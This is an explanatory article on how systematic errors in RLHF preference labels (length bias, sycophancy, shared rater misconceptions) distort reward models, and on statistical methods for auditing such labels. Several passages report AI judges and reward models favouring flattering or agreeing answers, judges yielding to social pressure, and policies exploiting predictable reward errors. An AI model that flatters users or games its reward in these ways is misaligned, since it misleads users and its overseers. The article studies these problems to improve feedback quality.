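# Identifying Systematically Wrong Feedback in Learned Reward Signals

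## What makes feedback systematically wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can define a good output in advance, especially for the large language models behind chat assistants. A rater (a person or another AI system) compares two responses and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its scores then guide the language model's training.

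Many of the mistakes raters make do little harm because they go in both directions and cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Others follow a pattern and do not cancel out. If raters tend to pick the longer answer whether or not it is better, the reward model rewards length, and the language model drifts towards long answers. Such errors are also hard to see in the data because of how developers fit a reward model.

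### From judgements to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that collecting preference data starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two responses to each prompt, and a rater marks one as preferred. The prompt, the two responses and the label make a preference pair. Professional human raters label the data for the most popular models, though AI raters can do it far more cheaply. Academic studies find that AI-labelled preference data perform about as well as human-labelled data, but according to Lambert, the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

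The reward model is usually a copy of the same instruction-following model with one small layer added, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. To fit that number to the labels, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

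P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Solving the formula for that difference gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference, so log-odds are the natural unit for measuring how far a mistake in the labels moves the scores.

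The reward gap, g, is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss on a single preference pair, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(g) = ln(1 + e^(−g)).

The loss is 0.13 for a gap of +2, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 2.13 for a gap of −2. Training therefore increases the gap in favour of whichever response the rater chose. The formula does not include the quality of the responses. When many raters have judged the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each response equals the share of raters who chose it, whether or not they chose well.

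In the last step, the language model is trained with reinforcement learning and is usually called the policy. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the exact solution to an idealised version of this step. In that solution, the trained policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the response's score and β grows as the penalty weakens. If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^β, regardless of why it scored higher.

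### Proxy reward and true reward

Training uses a proxy reward, R, in place of the true reward, R*, which a fully informed and careful judge would give. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, uses these terms to describe systematic error: R might reflect the answers that fallible annotators judge to be correct, and R* the answers that are correct. Its analogy is a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed.

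Anthropic grants that in some cases the difference between R and R* may not matter for training. It becomes dangerous when the policy can predict it. The proxy reward R is the true reward R* plus the error R − R*, so a policy with no information about where the error will fall can raise its expected score only by raising R*. A policy that can predict the error has a second source of reward. This source may well be the easier one to exploit, since padding an answer or agreeing with the user is usually easier than being right, and the training process rewards both alike. The problem also grows with the policy's ability, because modelling people well includes modelling their errors. For a property as simple as length, though, trial and error would probably be enough. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training continues past the point where R* stops rising and begins to fall.

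### Random and systematic error

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a common formalisation in which a rater's feedback is a function of the example and random noise. Random label errors come from the noise, so the chance of one does not depend on what the responses contain. When an error is systematic, it comes from the function, and its likelihood depends on some recognisable property of the response. These errors tend to go in the same direction whenever that property appears.

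Suppose 80% of careful judgements favour response A over response B (the remaining 20% may reflect legitimate differences between raters), and one label in five then flips at random. A's share falls to 68%, because it keeps four fifths of its 80% and gains one fifth of B's 20%. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75. A reward model fitted to these labels will still score A higher than B, but by less than it should. In general, a random error rate e multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so the majority still favours the same response as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

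Now suppose B is the longer answer, and raters record the wrong preference 60% of the time when the worse answer is longer. A keeps 40% of its 80% and gains 60% of B's 20%, for a total of 44%. The log-odds are now −0.24, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly scores the worse answer higher. More data makes this error more likely, since the chance that B fails to win a majority falls from about 13% with 100 labels to below one in a thousand with 1,000.

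The overall error rate does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that careful judges would agree on every pair, that the worse answer is longer in a third of pairs, and that raters err on 60% of those and nowhere else. One label in five is then wrong, as in the random case. A reward model that ranked responses perfectly by quality would match 80% of the labels, while one that only counted words would match 87%, because raters chose the longer answer in every pair where it was better and in 60% of the pairs where it was worse. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, the word-counting model would have matched only 60%.

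Much smaller shifts can matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgement shifts under sustained stress, perhaps towards responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain shifts the preference probability by δ, the average shifts by fδ, however many labels there are. A shift from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the difference in scores, but it recurs across a whole class of prompts, and the policy step exponentiates it. With an illustrative β of 10, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by more than three.

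The same paper shows why a large workforce offers less protection than its size suggests. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may err together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the shift fδ, but it makes the shift harder to measure. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems has yet to be measured. The arithmetic doesn't depend on stress and would hold for any tendency the raters share.

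### What the reward model's loss cannot show

An obvious way to look for wrong labels is to fit a reward model and inspect the pairs where it disagrees with the rater. Agreement here means only that the model scores the rater's preferred response higher (a positive reward gap). The model can agree or disagree with a label, and the label can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Reward model agrees with the label (positive gap, low loss) | Reward model disagrees with the label (negative gap, high loss) |
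|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | The model has learned a sound preference | The model has missed something, or has learned a bias that this label contradicts |
| **Label wrong** | The model has absorbed the rater's error | The model has resisted the rater's error |

The loss depends only on the reward gap. If two preference pairs each have a gap of +2, both have a loss of 0.13, even if one label is right and the other is wrong. A test that uses only the loss, whether it applies a threshold or ranks the whole dataset, can't distinguish the two pairs, so it can't detect a wrong label that the model has learned to fit.

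The kind of error determines whether a high loss is a sign of a wrong label. In the random example, 68% of labels favour A, the better answer, and a well-fitted reward model has a loss of 0.39 on those labels and 1.14 on the labels for B. Sorting by loss therefore puts the wrong labels at the top. In the length example, only 44% of labels favour A, so the loss is 0.82 on the correct labels and 0.58 on the wrong ones. An engineer who deletes the pairs with the highest loss in that dataset will delete correct labels first and make it more biased.

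A reward model can learn to agree with a wrong label in two ways. It may memorise the individual pair, which developers can limit by training for a single pass through the data. Lambert describes this as the usual precaution against overfitting. Or it may learn a general rule, such as "longer is better", that thousands of other pairs support. A single pass does not prevent the model from learning such a rule. To detect it, the auditor needs information from outside the original labels, such as a small set of examples that experts have labelled carefully.

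### Length bias and sycophancy

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines two errors of this kind that have received particular attention. Length bias is the tendency of raters to prefer longer responses, regardless of the quality of the content, because they believe longer responses are more informative or helpful. Sycophancy bias is the tendency to favour responses that agree with or flatter the user, even when those responses are inaccurate or unhelpful.

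Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a testable definition of bias. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically with a property irrelevant to the task while the quality of the responses stays fixed. They count a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 as making an ordinary error of knowledge, because nothing irrelevant changed its verdict. This definition is too narrow for training, where errors of knowledge can also be systematic. If most raters share a misconception, averaging their ratings does not remove it.

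Length bias is hard to isolate because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate for human labels, in which a language model told to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two collections of human preferences. Chance would give 50%, so the labels lean slightly towards length, and some of that lean may be good judgement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from good judgement in AI raters by using two kinds of pair. In one, the longer response contained filler; in the other, the shorter response was a truncated version of a complete one. All five AI judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, but they differed on the padded pairs. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores favour length, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini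 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the concise answer, at −0.12. Changing the AI rater can therefore change the direction of the error as well as its size.

Reward models pick up the preference for length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 model outputs with a reward model trained on a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and found a strong correlation between score and length. However, the longer outputs may have been better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It constructed pairs of responses that isolate one superficial feature at a time, and compared the verdicts of preference models (reward models and AI judges) with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper also found that these features were unevenly distributed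 between chosen and rejected responses in human-labelled data, a pattern that a reward model can learn.

The evidence on sycophancy shows a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a hint that the user held a mistaken belief, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The models favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions are far too common to dismiss as noise.

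Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a falsehood. An agreeable response may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and think the correction is wrong. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, though this remains a conjecture. They also prove that, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the average log-odds between endorsing and correcting responses determine which group gets the higher average reward. This may not be the group that wins more often. For example, if raters prefer endorsement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, endorsement wins more often overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative and the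 reward favours correction.

Using AI raters does not remove the biases toward length and sycophancy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, notes that AI judges favour longer answers more than humans do. Zhou and colleagues measured both biases by rewriting pairs of responses so that the worse one gained the biasing feature and the better one lost it, and counting how many correct verdicts flipped. Among 11 AI judges that give verdicts in text, length cues flipped between 11% and 74% of correct verdicts, and sycophantic cues between 8% and 50%. For seven reward models, the ranges were 13% to 38% and 11% to 21%. The weakest of these judges are now old, and some of the flipping reflects instability rather than bias. For one of the strongest reward models, across all the biases that applied to it, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong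 to right, a difference that just misses conventional statistical significance. For nearly all the other judges, clearly more verdicts went from right to wrong than the reverse.

Written instructions don't guarantee correct feedback either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of an AI rater working under a constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the fitted model still rewarded sycophancy. The model scored responses using a weighted checklist of named behaviours, so the researchers could see the weight it gave to sycophancy. Ordinary reward models have no such list, and their accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of error. Zhou and colleagues found two reward models that both got about 83% of unaltered comparisons right, although one was twice as easy to mislead as the other.

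## Estimating how much of the feedback is wrong

The most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have careful people judge a sample of the preference pairs again, because a reward model's loss cannot reveal an error that the model has learned. A hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate if the auditor chooses them well and controls what the new raters can see.

### Auditing a random sample

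The auditor first writes a labelling standard, which states what counts as a better response and which consideration takes priority when two conflict. Without a standard, a new label may differ from the old one only because the two raters used different criteria. For example, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), crowdworkers on the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) had to elicit harmful responses with no explicit guidelines on what constituted harm, and then pick the more harmful of two responses. Two raters with different ideas of harm could both follow those instructions and give opposite labels.

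Next, the auditor draws pairs at random from the whole dataset, and new raters label them without seeing the original labels, since a person who sees an existing label may find reasons to justify it. The two responses should appear in random order, and the raters need the options "tie" and "both bad". In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three annotators compared 150 pairs of anonymised responses with a tie option, and chose a tie in 8% to 11% of cases. Without that option, they would have had to guess. Because a guess contradicts an earlier label about half the time, ties alone could add four to six percentage points to the apparent error rate.

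Suppose the new raters reverse 13 of 100 labels. The best single estimate of the error rate is 13%, but another random sample would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. If p is the observed share, n the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here the Wilson interval is 7.8% to 21.0%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 6.4% to 19.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both on simulated data. With 100 observations, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it has zero width when a sample contains no errors. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The range narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 52 wrong labels in 400, it is about 10% to 17%.

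The interval accounts only for sampling error, but the new raters also make mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image labels, measured such mistakes using control images with known labels. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If p is the share of all labels that a reviewer rejects, f the share of correct labels rejected, and m the share of wrong labels accepted, the corrected error rate is (p − f) / (1 − f − m). If a reviewer with the same error rates as that annotator rejected 13 of 100 labels, the corrected estimate would be 18%, with an interval of about 11% to 30%. This interval does not include uncertainty in the 29% figure.

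The same audit counts unclear cases first as all correct, then as all wrong. If the raters in the example had also marked nine pairs as ties or "both bad", the observed rate would lie between 13% and 22%. The choice of raters also matters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

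### Errors confined to rare prompts

A random sample can miss a severe error that affects few prompts. Suppose that in 1% of prompts the user states a mistaken medical belief, and that raters prefer the response endorsing it 90% of the time. A random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt and a 92% chance of containing at most two. These errors add less than one percentage point to the overall error rate, too little to notice in an interval 13 points wide, but a policy could still learn from them to endorse medical mistakes.

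Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the dataset into kinds of prompt, or strata, and drawing a set number of pairs from each. If the auditor takes 50 pairs from the rare kind and 45 are wrong, the interval for that stratum runs from 79% to 96%. The auditor then estimates the overall error rate by weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of the dataset. If 12 of 100 pairs from the remaining 99% are wrong, the overall rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 12%, or 12.8%. Pooling the two samples without weights would overstate the rate at 38%, because the auditor oversampled the rare stratum.

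*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI system should apply a user's remembered preferences, used a milder version of this design. The researchers took one pair for each of the 45 preferences and sampled another 155 in proportion to the size of each group. Two annotators both confirmed the original direction of 180 labels and both reversed 16. All 16 reversals came from the 107 pairs whose descriptions the researchers had revised beforehand, so the error rate was about 15% among revised pairs and zero among the other 93. Zero errors in 93 pairs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. *PairPref* also warns that its rates describe the revised sample, not the full set of 1,227 pairs.

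Stratification isolates only the errors that somebody has thought to look for, so known biases are a sensible place to start. In the earlier example dataset, one label in five is wrong, and raters err only when the worse answer is longer. If the auditor splits the labels by whether they favour the longer or the shorter answer, the error rates are 23% and zero respectively. Such a gap between strata is evidence of systematic error.

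### Published estimates

Relabelling by hand is slow, so researchers also use models to check whole datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a model's predictions. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. Pan and colleagues call these estimated noise ratios but report no human check of the flagged labels.

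Much of this range probably reflects how easy the labels are to predict. The method scores responses one at a time, and HH-RLHF's 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of its training pairs, so each response seems to have had its own label, chosen or rejected. That label is hard to predict from the response alone, because a poor response can be chosen over a worse one. For PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer, Pan and colleagues made the labels by splitting a numerical score into high and low, and those labels are easier to predict.

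Predictable labels can still be wrong. If raters consistently preferred long answers, their labels would be easier to predict, so Cleanlab would flag fewer of them. Pan and colleagues concede that their training method may struggle when errors resemble systematic patterns in clean data, yet they treat the three collections with the lowest ratios as reliable ground truth. HelpSteer is one of the three, but *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored its pairs with an independent reward model and found reward gaps clustered around zero, which suggests that most pairs contain responses of similar quality.

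In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) combined reward models with human review. They counted how many of eight reward models, all with high scores on the public benchmark RewardBench, agreed with each label in Anthropic-HH. None of the models agreed with 7.11% of the labels, and one to three agreed with another 18.66%, so over 25% of the dataset had low or no agreement. That share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

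They then took 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and asked three annotators to choose between "chosen is better", "rejected is better", "both are good" and "both are bad", and to explain each choice. The annotators upheld more of the original labels as the committee's agreement rose, so the committee's votes help indicate which labels are right. From the annotators' choices and explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. Each column below gives their shares within one kind of problem.

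| Source of unreliability | Annotators reversed a label that no model supported | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
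| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the cases in the first row are clearly label errors. In one of them, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking together. Many of the other cases have no correct label, which is why Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" option from the start.

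The 64% figure is based on at most 40 pairs, so a 95% interval would run from about 48% to 77% at best. In the table, it is the share of pairs in the group no model supported that were human mistakes, but the paper later describes it as the share of all human mistakes that fall in that group.

### Disagreement with models is not an error rate

A model can object to a correct label and accept a wrong one. If it objects to a share t of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, and the true error rate is p, it will flag q = tp + f(1 − p) of the dataset. Solving for p gives

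p = (q − f) / (t − f).

The committee of models used by Yeh and colleagues flagged 25.8% of labels by giving them low or no agreement. If it flags 80% of wrong labels and 15% of correct ones, the true error rate is 17%. If it flags 60% and 5%, the true rate is 38%. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but they show that the error rate can't be determined from the flag rate alone. The auditor also needs a human-checked sample that includes both flagged and unflagged labels.

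*Hard or Mislabeled?* applied this formula to AI judges of image labels. In one group of images, the judges flagged 65% of the wrong labels and, after a correction for the annotator's misses, none of the correct ones, so the estimated error rate was 47%. In another collection, they flagged 7% of the wrong labels and 1% of the correct ones. Because those two rates are so close, an error of one percentage point in the overall flag rate moves the estimate by 17 points, so the formula is of little use there.

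Models share some of the raters' biases, so they tend to accept systematic errors, and agreement among several models is only limited evidence that a label is correct. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, four people reviewed 50 pairs on which three AI judges had agreed. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs, and their consensus matched the AI label on only 77.4% of those. An auditor who treated the AI judges' labels as the truth would have counted many sound human labels as errors.

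### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Asking raters to confirm their own labels might cost less than hiring new raters to check them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, after the participant had chosen, the next page showed the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it.

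Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share that went undetected, but the interval treats the swaps as independent, and 11 people made all 18 detections. In 21% of swaps, the participant's justification praised something in the substituted response. In 34.5% it matched the response they had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to trace to either response. Some participants may have noticed a swap without reporting it, since nine who had flagged nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

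The experiment shows that people can defend a label they never gave, which is a good reason to hide the original labels during an audit. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because participants made them before the swap. Professional raters might be less likely to defend a swapped label, especially as their software often keeps both responses on screen. The participants' original choices also matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

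Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Each chose between two responses and explained its choice, and the experimenter then calmly told the judge it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. A judge could reject the statement by rereading its explanation, so Wu repeated the test with the explanation removed. Acceptance rose significantly for four judges, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%), but six still almost never accepted the false statement. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but argued for the other response, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the 13 judges with valid results. An auditor who asks an AI judge to reconsider a label should therefore avoid hinting at the desired answer.

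The third experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of HH-RLHF's training labels, trained two kinds of model on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The average reward gap on the test pairs fell by half at an estimated 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the rater's choice higher, changed little at first. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30%, and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance.

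Accuracy changed little because random errors shrink the gap between a pair's scores without reversing it. A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful, since a developer could restore it by multiplying every score by a constant. More worryingly, at 10% corruption, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of the rankings went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

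Random corruption also made the reward models rely more on length. Wu reports that the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption and then fell to 0.15 at 50%, so the effect is smaller than Wu's comparison suggests.

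Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Errors in labels with small gaps may therefore do disproportionate damage.

### What held-out accuracy can and cannot reveal

Accuracy on held-out pairs can show that a reward model has learned almost nothing, as it did when Wu reversed half the labels. It can also reveal smaller problems when there is a clean reference. A statistical test comparing the verdicts of one corrupted model with those of one clean model detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. But developers rarely have a model they know is clean, and a single accuracy figure gives them little to compare.

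Ordinary test pairs come from the same raters as the training data, so random errors in the test labels lower a good model's score, while a model that has learned the raters' bias scores higher for it. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

Cleaning the test set can raise accuracy without improving the model. Yeh and colleagues report 72% accuracy for a model trained and tested on the original Anthropic-HH, and 83% for one trained and tested on their cleaned version. Some of the 11-point gain may come from an easier test, since their cleaning removes ambiguous pairs and reverses labels that the whole committee disagreed with.

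Held-out accuracy is more informative when the test labels come from a trusted set, a small set that experts have labelled carefully, and when the developer reports accuracy separately for each suspected bias. For example, if the better answer is longer in two thirds of the trusted pairs, a reward model that only counts words scores 67% overall, about what a mediocre model without this bias might achieve. Splitting the pairs by length shows that its accuracy is 100% where the better answer is longer and zero where it is shorter.

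## Separating disagreement among raters from error

When two raters give a preference pair opposite labels, neither is necessarily wrong, because many pairs have no single correct answer. One rater may have misread a response, which calls for a corrected label, or the prompt may have been ambiguous, which calls for clearer instructions. The raters may also want different things from an assistant, in which case there is nothing to correct. An auditor who doesn't distinguish these causes may delete sound labels as errors or keep mistakes as differences in taste.

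### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four annotators chose between the responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers needed the individual annotations to see them.

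To find out why raters diverged, they read 100 such pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
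| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
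| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in the task class asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the assistant described itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors, and that over 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their evidence shows what divides raters more clearly than whether anyone made a mistake. They classified pairs by reading the responses, which rarely show whether a rater was careless. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a misplaced click can look like a difference in taste. Even the "errors" row refers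 to flaws in the responses, which some raters may miss and others may forgive. Length, the most common cause, also overlaps with the length bias described earlier. The same label can come from a rater who wants more detail, which is a preference, or from one who assumes that the longer answer must be more accurate, which is a mistake.

Asking the raters can resolve some of these cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving more than one label if they wished, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their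 own explanation for it.

By that test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. The other 749 still averaged 1.5 labels per item, so a good deal of disagreement remained. According to the first sentence of one item, a newspaper's price for inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. According to the second, it was up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, and another said the second sentence followed from the first. Both later rejected their own reasoning, which left only the label "neutral".

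The same method could work for preference pairs if raters write a short reason with each label. Hiding who wrote each reason matters because participants in Wu's experiment often defended choices they had never made. However, the method finds only errors that raters recognise on reflection, so a rater who still believes a false medical claim a month later will approve the label again.

### How reward models score divided pairs

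A reward model should give two responses similar scores when raters are evenly split between them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 do this. They trained some on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label. On held-out pairs, both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

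The researchers then used the size of the reward gap to predict which pairs had divided raters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. The standard models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a small reward gap did not indicate that raters disagreed.

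Majority labels explain part of this result because they remove the disagreement among raters before training begins. Training on every label preserves it, but the model still has to infer from the text whether raters would disagree about a new pair. Perhaps it learns that raters usually prefer the more detailed response, and applies that rule even where they disagree about whether the detail is welcome.

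Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did somewhat better. The best reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard models or slightly less so. These AUROCs are too low to sort individual pairs reliably, so developers still need several human labels on at least a sample of pairs.

An AI judge can also hide disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where raters' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When raters were divided and only one of the two responses complied with the request, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A dataset labelled by this judge would appear to show a settled preference for compliance, even though raters disagreed about these refusals.

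### Weighing votes by each rater's reliability

When a pair does have a correct answer, an accurate rater's vote should count for more than a careless rater's. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which the auditor doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records and showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the true responses.

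Their method starts from a provisional set of labels, usually based on the votes, and alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. One step estimates each rater's error rates as if the current labels were correct. The other recalculates the probability of each label from the votes and those error rates:

P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(vote₁ | k) × θ₂(vote₂ | k) × …

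Here π(k) is the overall frequency of label k, and θ₁(vote₁ | k) is the probability that rater 1 gives that vote when k is correct. The steps repeat until the estimates converge. The method uses a separate error rate for each rater and true label, so it can represent a rater who tends to choose whichever response appears first.

Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and they vote A, B and B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the support for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the support for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, so the method selects A even though the majority voted for B.

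The method can infer those accuracies from how often the raters agree. If two raters have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they agree with probability

½ [1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)].

In the example, the accurate rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 52% of the time. These three agreement rates are enough to solve for the three accuracies, except that accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same rates, with every right and wrong answer swapped. Of the two solutions, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the one that better matches the majority vote.

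The method therefore relies on the majority being right more often than wrong. It also assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the method's key assumption. This assumption fails when raters share a bias.

Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, and a third picks the better answer 90% of the time. As in the earlier example dataset, the better answer is longer in two thirds of pairs. The two length-biased raters always agree with each other, and the careful rater agrees with each of them 63% of the time. From these rates, the method estimates that the biased raters are 100% accurate and the careful one is 63% accurate, but their true accuracies are 67% and 90%. More pairs would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong figures.

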